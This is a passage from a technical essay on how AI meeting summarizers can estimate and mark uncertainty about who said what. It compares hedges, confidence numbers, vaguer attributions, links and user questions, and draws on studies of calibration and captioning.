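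A model that is bad at judging two voices may still be good at checking a name in a transcript, which is a different task. But there are reasons for caution with text too. In Xu's experiment with linked models, Qwen gave almost the same answers when asked if its memory contained someone else's text, whether or not it did. Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but they can't assume that an ordinary summarizer already does this.

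When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a vote on doubtful speaker labels, they ignored any answer with a stated confidence below 0.9. They did not test this threshold without the vote, so its own effect is unclear.

### Comparing several summaries

Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so a second summary of the same meeting may attribute a statement to a different person. If a summarizer runs ten times and attributes a promise to Ben in seven summaries and to Ana in three, the software could treat 0.7 as the summarizer's confidence that Ben made the promise.

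Ten summaries cost about ten times as much to generate as one, and the estimate is still rough. If the summarizer would choose Ben 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error with ten runs is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or about 0.14. It would be unsurprising for five or nine of the ten runs to choose Ben. With 100 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.05.

Whole summaries are also hard to compare, because one may leave out the promise and another may say that "the team" made it. Asking "Who promised the security review?" ten times and counting the answers takes less computation. But a model may answer that question correctly even after getting the name wrong in a long summary, where it has many other statements to keep track of.

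Agreement between runs shows only that the summarizer is consistent. If the transcript puts Ana's name beside Ben's promise, a careful summarizer will name Ana every time, and its apparent confidence will be 100%. Similarly, if the mail program has removed the sender lines from the forwarded email about the outage, every run may attribute the vendor's accusation to the manager.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Joint Speaker Diarization and Identification*, McKnight, Hogg and colleagues (2023) also used repeated runs, here to measure uncertainty in audio models. They switched off random parts of the network in each run and measured how much the predictions varied. Using this variation to combine three models gave a diarization error rate (DER) of 9.3%, slightly better than the 9.7% of the best single model.

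In a separate experiment, the model tended to be less certain when it was wrong. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.93 bits for correct predictions and 1.90 bits for wrong ones. However, all the recordings came from four meetings of the same four people, whose voices the models had learned in training. A notetaker often has to handle voices it has never heard.

### Checking each claim against the source

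An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Software can give it a passage from the transcript and the claim "Ben will finish the security review by Friday", then treat a low score as a sign that the claim may be wrong. Each comparison takes little compute because the model can be small. But checking a summary with 20 claims against a transcript with 500 turns would take 10,000 comparisons, unless other software first found the relevant passages.

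*Where did you get that?*, by B, Conroy and colleagues, provides evidence on this method. The study is for analysts who have to know the source of everything they report. It uses "attribution" in a different sense, to mean linking a sentence in a summary to the text that supports it. The report came out in November 2025, but the experiments date from 2023 and used GPT-3.5 for the machine-written summaries.

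In one test, an entailment model and an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, each searched for text to support 30 sentences from human-written news summaries. Three annotators thought the embedding model found better support overall, but it was also more likely to select text that contradicted the summary. When each model selected one sentence, shown with its neighbors, this happened in 10% of their judgments for the embedding model and none for the entailment model. When each selected three sentences, the figures were 10% and 7%.

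Entailment models tend to give low scores to paraphrased summaries, because a summary sentence often combines facts from several places and no single source sentence implies all of it. This problem is worse in conversations, where a promise may be split between one person's question and another's "Yes". A low score could mean that the name is wrong or only that the summarizer combined two turns.

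An embedding model would find the right part of the conversation more easily, but it would be a poor way to check the speaker's name, because similarity measures can miss swapped speakers.

One possible remedy is to run the entailment check with each participant's name in turn. Suppose the claim scores 0.30 with Ben's name and 0.05 with Ana's. Both scores are low, perhaps because of the paraphrase, but only the name changed, so the difference should mostly reflect the name. Checking every name multiplies the number of comparisons by the number of participants.

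B and colleagues also found that summaries were easier to check if software first selected the important sentences and GPT-3.5 only rewrote them. For news articles, annotators judged that 5.6% of the matches contradicted the summary, compared with 13.3% when GPT-3.5 summarized the articles directly. Part of this advantage came from the test's design, since the software had only the selected sentences to search. Rewriting also caused errors. In one cybersecurity report, GPT-3.5 changed the chance that attackers had compromised a network from "likely" to "highly likely".

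The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a contradiction. In the test with three sentences, one annotator marked 2 contradictions, another marked 12 and the third marked none. A developer who used such judgments to set the threshold for a warning could get very different results from different annotators.

Entailment checks, like repeated summaries, can't detect a wrong speaker label in the transcript. If the transcript attributes Ben's promise to Ana, the transcript supports the false claim that Ana made the promise.

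### Combining the estimates

Suppose the software gives these probabilities for who said "I'll have the security review done by Friday": Ana 0.60, Ben 0.35 and Chen 0.05. They are well calibrated and include any doubt about matching labels to names. The transcript shows only Ana's name, and the summarizer preserves the right link between a statement and its label 95% of the time. The chances that two possible attributions are right are:

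"Ana": 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

"One of the engineers": (0.60 + 0.35) × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The second calculation needs Ben's probability as well as Ana's. If a service returned only Ana's probability, 0.60, the remaining 0.40 could belong to Ben, to Chen, or be split among several people. The chance that "one of the engineers" is right could then be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.95. Probabilities for every speaker, like those from pyannoteAI, avoid this problem. They need processing first, because each one estimates whether a person is talking at a given moment, and they can add up to more than 1 when people talk at the same time.

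Both calculations ignore errors that cancel. For example, when Ben is the speaker, the label might wrongly show Ana, and the summarizer might misread it and name Ben. Since the summarizer loses the right link only 5% of the time, these cases can add at most 0.05 to either result.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, meaning that the summarizer is no more likely to make a mistake when the speaker label is doubtful. Crosstalk can break this assumption. If Ana and Ben talk over each other, the label becomes less certain, and the transcript may also split the promise into fragments, which makes it harder to summarize. If the summarizer preserved the right link only 80% of the time in such passages, the chance of a correct attribution would be 0.48 for "Ana" and 0.76 for "one of the engineers". Developers should therefore measure the summarizer's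 reliability on both difficult and clean passages.

The assumption also fails if the summarizer tends to override labels that don't make sense, such as by crediting Ben when the transcript shows Ana answering her own question. It is then more likely to depart from a label when the label is wrong, so its departures are no longer accidents that happen 5% of the time.

Another approach takes more computation but avoids the multiplication. The software could make 20 copies of the transcript, with the promise under Ana's name in 12, Ben's in 7 and Chen's in 1, then summarize each copy and check whether the name in the summary matches the one in that copy. This would show how the summarizer handles this passage under each possible label. If several lines share the same doubtful label, the software should change them together, because they probably have the same speaker.

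Shared labels also affect how errors are spread across a summary. If the software has confused Ana's and Ben's voiceprints, it may attribute every promise by either of them to the wrong person. Even if each attribution has a well-calibrated confidence of 0.57, the names in Dora's summary could all be right or all be wrong, rather than about half of them being right.

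## Ways to mark an uncertain attribution

Suppose the software gives a 0.57 chance that Ana promised the security review and a 0.90 chance that one of the two engineers did. Dora will plan around the promise, but she sees neither figure unless the summary shows the doubt somehow. Without a mark, the summary would read "Ana promised the security review by Friday." It could instead take one of these forms:

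| Form | The promise in that form |
|---|---|
| Hedge | "Someone, probably Ana, promised the security review by Friday." |
| Number | "Ana (57% likely) promised the security review by Friday." |
| Named alternatives | "Ana or Ben promised the security review by Friday." |
| Coarser attribution | "One of the engineers promised the security review by Friday." |
| Open gap | "Someone (speaker unclear) promised the security review by Friday." |
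| Visual mark | "*Ana* promised the security review by Friday", with italics for doubtful names |
| Link | "Ana promised the security review by Friday (listen at 12:40)." |
| General notice | "Speaker names are automatic and may be wrong", once at the top |
| Question to the user | "Who promised the security review by Friday: Ana, Ben or someone else?" |

Hedges, confidence numbers, alternative names, less specific attributions and gaps where a name would go are part of the sentence, so anyone who copies the sentence normally copies the doubt too. Formatting, links and notices can be lost in copying, which leaves the plain claim that Ana made the promise.

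### Doubt about the speaker and doubt about the words

"Ana may have agreed to finish the review by Friday" is a poor way to mark a doubtful speaker, because it could also express other doubts. It could be unclear whether Ana was the person who agreed, whether she said "I can" or "I can't" on a noisy recording, or whether she meant a clear "OK, Friday" as a promise. Dora needs to find out who spoke in the first case, and to ask Ana what she said or meant in the other two.

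The summary can avoid the confusion by placing the doubt next to whatever is doubtful:

- Speaker: "Someone, possibly Ana, agreed to finish the review by Friday."
- Words: "Ana said that she either can or can't finish the review by Friday (recording unclear)."
- Meaning: "Ana said 'OK, Friday', which may have been a promise to finish the review."

If Ana herself was unsure, quotation marks can show that the hedge is hers: "Ana said she would 'probably' finish by Friday."

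Conversation analysts, who study how people take turns and respond to each other, put doubtful material in parentheses and also mark doubt about the speaker separately from doubt about the words. According to their guide to *uncertain transcription*, parentheses around a speaker's name mean that the identification is likely but uncertain, and parentheses around words mean the same for the wording. Empty parentheses in place of a name mean that the transcriber could not identify the speaker. If a stretch of talk could be heard in two ways, the transcriber gives both, separated by a slash.

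Transcripts of cockpit recordings from US air accident investigations use codes to identify speakers. A voice picked up by the cockpit microphone has the prefix CAM and a number for the crew member, such as 1 for the pilot in command. If nobody could identify the voice, a question mark replaces the number. The reader then knows that the speaker is unidentified, but also that the voice came from the cockpit rather than over the radio. Other symbols mark unintelligible and questionable words. Court transcripts commonly use the label "unidentified speaker".

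These conventions are compact, but only trained readers know them. Dora could easily think the brackets in "(Ana) promised the review" were a typo. A summary for the general public has to express the same distinctions in ordinary words.

### Hedges

Writing "Someone, probably Ana" adds two words and shows Dora whom to ask first, but not who else it might have been. The hedge remains when the sentence is copied or read aloud, as long as nobody shortens it. It can easily be lost in a task list, where the "owner" field holds only a name.

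Readers respond to hedges. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. It also rose with the length of the explanation, though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explaining why it's unclear who spoke could therefore make readers more confident in the name given, and a short hedge is probably safer.

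The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where a person had happened to see the matching wording. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the models' ordinary explanations. They were no better at answering multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they distrusted. Dora is in a better position because she can ask Ana.

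A developer has to decide which word to use for a probability of 0.57. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) based its choice of words on a 2022 meta-analysis of 35 common expressions, which ordered them from "impossible" to "definite" by the average probability people gave them. But an average can hide disagreement. One colleague may read "probably Ana" as slightly more likely than not, and another as nearly certain.

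Another AI may also read the hedge, for example when an assistant turns a week of meeting summaries into a report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that many models convert hedges to numbers much as people do on average. But the models were more likely than people to confuse the speaker's uncertainty about a statement with their own. If a summary says "possibly Chen" promised a security review, a model might treat the attribution as less likely than the summarizer meant because Chen works in sales. It might treat "possibly Ana" as more likely than the summarizer meant because of her job, although the summarizer may already have taken that into account.

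### Hedges on the wrong sentences

A hedge helps only if it appears mainly on wrong attributions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it from 24 similar ones. The AI can confuse two pink spirals much as a summarizer can confuse two engineers.

The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. For each move, people said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. They saw different versions of the AI's message:

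| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges based on the AI's own stated uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

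With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding well-placed hedges worked about as well as showing people the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to place those hedges, and a real system doesn't have those answers.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty often fell on moves that were right, and people then accepted those moves 49% of the time instead of 87%. People who saw these hedges were no better, and possibly worse, at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the descriptions. The AI's uncertainty was an especially poor guide for the moves in this study, where it separated right from wrong no better than chance.

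Speaker confidence scores can do better than chance, so hedges based on them should be more useful. But most of the puzzle moves were wrong, whereas even the least certain speaker labels in a meeting are mostly right, so hedging them might make Dora lose confidence in many correct names.

The descriptions helped because people could compare the piece the AI had chosen with the one they had asked for. The descriptions didn't express any doubt, and people thought the AI sounded just as confident. A summary could do something similar by quoting the original words: "Ana promised the security review ('I'll have the security review done by Friday')." Ben may recognize the sentence as his own, and Dora, who heard it in the meeting, may remember who said it. But the quotation more than doubles the length of the sentence, and a reader who wasn't there gains little from it.

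### Numbers

"Ana (57% likely)" is more exact than "probably Ana". It lets Dora compare two doubtful names, and software can sort attributions by it. But Dora could easily misread it as a 57% chance that Ana will finish by Friday, especially if she hears the sentence read aloud. "57% likely to be the speaker" is clearer, but longer.

Even a reader who understands what the number refers to may not know what to do with it. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people saw an AI's confidence score with each recommendation. They accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. The same could happen to an executive who reads the summary and has never met Ana or Ben, while a manager who knows both can quickly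 ask them about an attribution with a low number.

A summary with fifteen percentages would take effort to read, and most of them would show only that a name is probably right. Numbers work better in the data behind the summary, in a field labeled "speaker confidence" that other programs can interpret correctly. The program that displays the summary can then select which ones to put into words. The field is lost when someone copies the visible text, so the wording has to convey the doubt without it.

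### Alternatives, coarser attributions and gaps

A summary can make a broader claim that is more likely to be true, instead of attaching doubt to one name. If Ana and Ben are the only engineers at the meeting, "Ana or Ben" and "one of the engineers" have the same 0.90 chance of being right, but they give readers different information.

"Ana or Ben promised the security review" shows Dora that the source is uncertain and gives her two people to ask. It is still clear when copied into an email or read aloud. A list of four possible speakers is tiresome to read and names people who probably didn't make the promise. Another AI might read "Ana or Ben" as an agreement that either of them could do the review, especially if a task list changes the wording to "Ana or Ben will finish the security review by Friday." Writing "Either Ana or Ben promised it (speaker unclear)" prevents this but adds a few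 words.

"One of the engineers" is easier to read, but readers may not recognize it as a sign of doubt, because people often write this way when the name doesn't matter or they want to be discreet. How far the phrase narrows down the speaker also depends on the reader. Dora knows that the meeting had two engineers, but if Chen forwards the summary to a customer, the phrase could refer to anyone in the engineering department. An AI that later reads the summary together with the list of participants may replace the phrase with a name, since the phrase doesn't show that an earlier system tried to identify the speaker and couldn't.

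Leaving the speaker unnamed, as in "speaker unclear", avoids naming the wrong person, but in this case it also leaves out that the speaker was almost certainly an engineer. This suits a promise when its likely speakers have nothing useful in common or there is almost no evidence of who made it. Readers notice a missing name more readily than a broader attribution such as "an engineer". But a person or an AI that needs to fill in a task's owner may put in whoever seems most plausible.

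*VocalEyes* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shows live captions through augmented-reality glasses and labels a voice "Unknown Speaker" until the person introduces themselves. The software then attaches the name to the voice. Wang and colleagues chose this label so that the system would not present a guess as a fact.

In a test of the system, 20 people each joined scripted meetings with three actors. They could name the current speaker 47% of the time with plain captions, 72% with names in the captions and a card showing the speaker's name, role and organization, and 87% when a marker also pointed to the speaker's face. The results suggest how much readers lose when a name is missing, but the study didn't compare "Unknown Speaker" with a guessed name, so it can't show whether leaving the name out prevented mistakes.

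It also suggests that they quickly come to trust the names they get. The full system identified the wrong speaker in about 12% of utterances, yet one participant said, "After the first couple of minutes, I stopped second-guessing it." People who use a notetaker that is usually right may also stop checking, which makes it more important to mark the names worth checking.

Unlike "speaker unclear", numbered labels show which statements came from the same unknown person. If "Speaker 2" promised the review and later asked for more time, Dora can tell that one person said both, even before she knows who it was. But if the software has merged two people under one label, their statements will falsely appear to come from one person.

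### Choosing how vague to be

A summarizer that can write "Ana", "one of the engineers" or "someone at the meeting" needs a way to decide how specific to be. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a method for factual questions that replaces a doubtful answer with a less specific one that is more likely to be true. They argue that this has an advantage over hedges, whose exact meaning is unclear and which later software may not be able to handle. A less specific answer is still an ordinary claim, so a person or program can use it without interpreting a word like "probably".

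The method works as follows:

1. A language model answers the same question 100 times.
2. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the software counts how many fall in each group.
3. The software starts with the most common answer and adds others to make larger and larger sets. Each set contains all the answers in the previous one.
4. A language model writes one claim for each set. The claim should cover every answer in the set and exclude the answers outside it.
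5. The software tests the claims on questions with known answers to find out how large the sets have to be for the claims to be right often enough.

The answer about the performer Pepi Litman's birthplace widened from "Kiev / Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

In the third step, the method adds similar answers first, even if others are more common. Suppose a model is asked when Brexit happened and usually answers 2020, sometimes 2016, and rarely 2019. The method adds 2019 before 2016, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe as one claim than "2016 or 2020".

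The last step provides a statistical guarantee. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, ε, and a small probability, α, that the test questions will give a misleading result. The software then looks for a set size for which

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen set size gives an error rate of 10% or less on new questions. The share of wrong claims in the test has to be far enough below 10% that it is unlikely to be the result of getting unusually easy questions by luck.

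The guarantee assumes that the test questions and the new questions are independent draws from the same source. It applies to the average over many claims, so a single claim, or all the claims about a difficult subject, can have a much higher chance of being wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on two datasets. SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches. The researchers used half of each dataset to choose the set size and the other half to test the method. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range on both datasets.

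On SimpleQA, though, the error rates they allowed ranged from 95% to 55%. Even the strictest guarantee allowed more than half of the claims to be wrong, because the questions were so hard for such a small model. The paper also reports that the method beat GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy, but this comparison favors vaguer answers because the scoring accepted claims less specific than the correct answer.

Telling the same small model to be less specific worked poorly. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence the researchers requested. After they trained it on examples from their method, it followed the requested level better, including on biographies, which were not in the training data. But it could still produce useless claims. When asked to make a birth date of May 8, 1994 safer, it first gave only the year, then, at a higher level of confidence, wrote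 that the person "was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate."

### Sets of possible speakers

Jiang and colleagues did not apply their method to speakers, but the idea extends naturally to attributions. The software could replace the counts of repeated answers with the probabilities that it gives to each speaker. With probabilities of 0.60 for Ana, 0.35 for Ben and 0.05 for Chen, the required total would determine the wording:

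| Required total | Possible speakers | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Ana | "Ana promised the security review by Friday." |
| 0.90 | Ana, Ben | "One of the engineers promised the security review by Friday." |
| 0.97 | Ana, Ben, Chen | "Someone other than Dora promised the security review by Friday." |

A developer would choose the total by running the summarizer on meetings where people have checked who said what, and counting how often the finished attributions are wrong. This test would cover the summarizer's mistakes as well as the diarization software's. The guarantee would hold even if the probabilities were poorly calibrated or the two kinds of mistake were not independent, but poor probabilities would make the summary vaguer than necessary.

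Adding similar answers first can be awkward for speakers. Suppose the probability of 0.35 belongs to Chen, a salesperson, instead of Ben. Ana and Chen together account for 0.95, but no natural phrase covers them both while leaving out Ben. If the method adds Ben first because he is an engineer like Ana, the set reaches only 0.65 and has to include Chen too. The shortest accurate description is then "someone other than Dora", although "Ana or Chen" is more specific and nearly as likely to be true. A summarizer should therefore be able to name the alternatives when the likely speakers have no useful description in common.

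The assumption behind the guarantee is also harder to satisfy. The developer needs data from many meetings because attributions from the same meeting are not independent, so a thousand from five meetings provide much less evidence than a thousand from five hundred. If all the meetings were recorded in quiet rooms with good microphones, the guarantee doesn't cover one recorded on a laptop in a noisy room.

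A summarizer can also keep its error rate low just by being vague. "Someone at the meeting promised the security review" will almost never be wrong about the speaker, but Dora learns nothing new from it.

### Visual marks

Italics, underlining or a faint background color can mark a doubtful name without adding words. Readers can ignore the mark when the name doesn't matter to them. But they won't know what it means unless the summary includes an explanation or they already know the convention.

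Most of the evidence on marking uncertain attributions comes from captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. In interviews for *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021), all the caption users wanted captions to identify speakers, and ten stressed that a color for each speaker was a useful shortcut. If color already identifies the speaker, it can't easily show doubt about the speaker as well.

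Caption users in a 2017 study by Berke and colleagues preferred italics, underlining and bold yellow text as marks for doubtful words, according to *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025). The students who helped design that interface preferred red squiggly lines to plain underlining because they knew the squiggles from word processors. For the same reason, readers of a summary may take a squiggle under "Ana" for a spelling error. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) says that marks for doubtful words can be useful but also distracting, and that hard-of-hearing participants in one study were more receptive to such features than deaf participants.

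Marks may not help people correct mistakes, either. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 people to correct three automatic transcripts while listening to the recordings once. One transcript had no marks, another had squiggly lines under the least certain words (about 4% of the total), and the third had them under 13–21% of the words. People reduced the error rate by about the same amount in each case: 47% without marks, 48% with a few and 45% with many.

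When there were only a few marks, people were more likely to fix marked errors. Since they fixed no more errors overall, the marks seem to have drawn their attention away from unmarked ones. In the researchers' separate test of nine speech recognition systems, about half of the words flagged as doubtful were correct, and about half of the errors had no flag. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while.

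Marks on speaker names could work better than marks on transcript words, because a summary has far fewer names than a transcript has words, and the reader can replay the recording. They could work worse if most of the marked names are correct. Readers are less likely to learn to ignore the marks if a summary marks only the two or three most doubtful commitments.

The greatest weakness of a visual mark is that when it doesn't reach the reader, the most likely name looks certain. Copying a summary into a chat program often removes the formatting, a screen reader may not announce italics, and an AI that receives only the plain text doesn't get the mark. A question mark after the name, as in "Ana (?)", survives copying, though it may puzzle someone listening to the summary.

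### Links to the recording

A link lets the reader check the evidence. If "listen at 12:40" plays Ben's promise, Dora can recognize his voice and correct the name in a few seconds. The link barely lengthens the sentence, but following it takes more attention than reading a hedge. Checking twenty statements at fifteen seconds each would take five minutes, so most readers will follow a link only when they have reason to doubt the name or a lot depends on it.

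A link alone doesn't supply that reason, and it may make a wrong name look better supported. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI answers, reports that access to sources may help them identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the support is weak. Dora could easily assume that someone has checked "Ana promised the security review (listen at 12:40)". If the summary adds a hedge to the link, as in "probably Ana (listen at 12:40)", she can see both that the name is doubtful and how to check it.

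The link must also lead to evidence that can reveal a wrong attribution. A link to the transcript would seem to confirm the summary, because the speaker label is wrong and puts Ana's name beside the promise. For the forwarded email about the outage, the link should open the whole thread where the vendor's text begins, since a link to the manager's message alone would leave the reader with the same confusion.

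A link to the recording helps only if the reader can open it. A customer may not have permission to hear the recording, or the company may delete recordings after a month. A link is useless in a summary read aloud, and another AI may see only a web address it can't open. The quoted words are a useful fallback because a participant can still recognize them.

### General notices

A notice such as "Speaker names are automatic and may be wrong" takes one line, however long the summary is. It warns readers that errors are possible, but it applies equally to a name with 99% confidence and one with 57%. A reader who believes it must either check every name or guess which ones to trust.

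The notice is also lost when someone copies a single sentence, which is when a reader may need it most. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, recognizes this problem in its cockpit transcripts. In the *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* for one accident, Brazy warns that transcribing a cockpit recording "is not a precise science". The transcript in the *Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Gregor, 2013) on an Asiana Airlines flight comes with a warning that parts of it could be misleading out of context and that readers should not draw conclusions from it alone. But anyone who quotes one line can leave out the warning.

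In the Board's transcripts, the notice explains the limits of the whole document, and question marks and other symbols show which voices and words are doubtful.

Apple used italics as a general signal that a notification had been summarized. In December 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's AI had summarized its news alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. The claim appeared under the BBC's name, so it was a misattribution as well as a factual error. In January 2025, Apple released an update that added the italics and paused summaries for news and entertainment apps.

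The italics distinguished summaries from original alerts but didn't show which summaries were doubtful, because accurate and false ones looked the same. A reader who noticed the italics could tell that the wording was not the BBC's, but still had to open the alerts to find out whether the BBC had made the claim. Apple evidently decided that the new formatting was not enough for news, at least for the time being.

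### Questions to the user

Asking "Who promised the security review by Friday: Ana, Ben or someone else?" is the only form that can remove the doubt, but it also demands the most from the reader. Ben can answer in seconds, and Dora may remember, but somebody who missed the meeting can't help, so the software has to choose whom to ask. People may copy or forward the summary before anyone answers, so it still needs another form, such as "Ana or Ben", until then.

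Models rarely ask for clarification on their own. In the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues also replayed the instructions to three OpenAI models. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. The models became more uncertain when the instructions were vague, but hardly at all when more similar pieces were available, although they then made many more mistakes. A summarizer choosing between two similar engineers might have the same weakness. Having the software trigger a question when speaker confidence is low would be safer than leaving the decision to the model.

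People can also answer yes to a prompt like "Ana promised the review. Correct?" without checking. Yamaguchi took precautions against this in a tool for labeling speakers, which won't produce a final file until the user has listened to every segment and confirmed it. The tool can also insert short fake segments during silences to catch users who approve labels without listening. This makes sense for people who label recordings professionally, but an office worker would soon abandon a notetaker that tested them this way. A milder precaution is to offer several names with none preselected.

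The summary should record the answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that meeting records distinguish names the system assigned from names a user confirmed, especially before software writes a summary or a list of action items. They also suggest linking each name to the original words and recording the confidence at the time. If Ben later says he never made the promise, Dora can see whether a person or a program attributed it to him.

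### Corrections during the meeting

Another approach is to show participants a running summary and let them correct it while they still remember who spoke. He, Guan and colleagues built such a system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025, revised 2026). Each participant gives a short voice sample at the start. The software transcribes the meeting as it happens, matches each segment of speech to the closest voice sample, and shows a short summary of the last ten segments. Anyone who notices a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."

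The software first looks for segments that seem to contain more than one voice and splits them. A language model then finds the words that the person meant and moves them to the right speaker. If that stretch of speech lasts 5 to 20 seconds, the system also saves it as a new voice sample, which helps it recognize that speaker later.

The researchers tested the system on 16 recorded AMI meetings. The meetings had ended years earlier, so GPT-4o simulated the participants' corrections. It compared each running summary with the true transcript and wrote a correction if it found a misattribution, up to 30 times per meeting. In a check on other meetings, 78.9% of its corrections were accurate.

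| Version of the system | DER | Speech given to the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 36.3% | 22.1% |
| With mixed segments split | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| With splitting and corrections | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| With splitting, corrections and new voice samples | 24.7% | 10.4% |

The complete system reduced DER by 32% and speech attributed to the wrong speaker by 53%. About two-fifths of that improvement came from splitting the segments, which requires no feedback. Correcting individual lines added nothing, perhaps because the corrected lines were a small part of each meeting and some of the corrections were wrong. Most of the benefit of the feedback came from the new voice samples, which improved the labels on everything the person said afterwards.

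Asking who made one doubtful promise may therefore improve many other attributions. Ben's promise is a poor one to ask about because it lasts only about three seconds, too short for a voice sample. If the attribution of a longer statement in the same voice is equally uncertain, asking about that statement could settle both.

The simulation probably overstates how much real participants would correct. GPT-4o had the true transcript and checked every summary, whereas people in a meeting are busy talking and may not notice a plausible wrong name. The summaries also presented every name as equally certain, so nothing drew attention to the doubtful ones. But a participant who does notice a mistake may well be right more than 78.9% of the time.

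He and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the system themselves. Three of them held three meetings and made 13 corrections, which took about 8% of the meeting time. A typical correction took 18.5 seconds, and the software recognized only nine of the 13. That is a lot of interruption for an ordinary meeting. A notetaker could reduce it by asking only about commitments whose speaker is uncertain, and by waiting for a pause or the end of the meeting, when Ben is still there to say that he was the speaker.

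## Choosing between naming, marking, generalising and asking

For the security review, the summary could name Ana plainly, add "probably" to her name, write "one of the engineers", or wait while the software asks Ben. The plain name is the easiest to read but has a 43% chance of being wrong. The other options take more of somebody's time or attention, so the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong name would do.

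### Comparing the expected costs

The choice between a name and a coarser attribution depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the name is right
- *p*ₛ, the chance that the coarser attribution is right
- *W*, the cost of a wrong attribution, including the cost to the person it names
- *V*, the cost of vagueness, which readers pay whenever they get a group instead of a name

The costs can be in any unit, such as minutes of work, because only their ratio matters.

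A name costs nothing if it is right and *W* if it is wrong, so on average:

cost of naming = (1 − *p*) × *W*

A coarser attribution is wrong less often, but its vagueness costs *V* every time. If a wrong group does as much harm as a wrong name:

cost of generalizing = (1 − *p*ₛ) × *W* + *V*

Naming is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than (1 − *p*ₛ) × *W* + *V*. Subtracting (1 − *p*ₛ) × *W* from both sides leaves (*p*ₛ − *p*) × *W* < *V*, and dividing by *W* gives the rule:

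name the person when *V* ÷ *W* > *p*ₛ − *p*

The combined estimates for the promise were 0.57 for "Ana" and 0.90 for "one of the engineers", a gap of 0.33. Naming Ana is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong name costs less than about three times as much as vagueness. The table compares the promise with a passing remark that has the same two probabilities:

| Statement | *W* | *V* | *V* ÷ *W* | Cost of "Ana" | Cost of "one of the engineers" |
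|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to finish the review | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Passing remark | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.2 |

The summary should generalize the promise and name Ana for the remark. The numbers here are invented, but a developer wouldn't need exact ones. With *V* at 1, generalizing the promise would still be the right choice for any *W* above about 3.

The rule depends on the gap between the two probabilities, so it can give odd results when both are low. If "Ana" had a 0.30 chance of being right and "one of the engineers" 0.35, the rule would favor attributing the promise to Ana, with a penalty of 7.0 against 7.5, even though she probably didn't make it. Neither form is suitable in that case, and the summarizer needs another option.

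*V* also varies with the reader. Dora can message two engineers in a minute. Chen only needs the date, so vagueness hardly affects him. A customer who has never met either engineer may be unable to act on the sentence.

The assumption about wrong groups is probably too harsh here. If Chen made the promise, "one of the engineers" would lead Dora to ask Ana and Ben. Both would deny making it, so she would soon know that something was wrong. If the loss from that mistake were only 4, the expected loss from the coarser attribution would be 0.10 × 4 + 1 = 1.4.

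### Marking, asking and leaving out

A hedge reduces the harm of a wrong name only if the reader checks it in time. Suppose that reading "someone, probably Ana" and sometimes asking Ana adds an average loss of 0.5 for Dora, and that Dora checks half of the time. The hedge's expected loss is then 0.43 × 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.65, which is lower than for the plain name but higher than for "one of the engineers". If Dora checked four times out of five, the hedge's expected loss would be 1.36, the lowest of the three.

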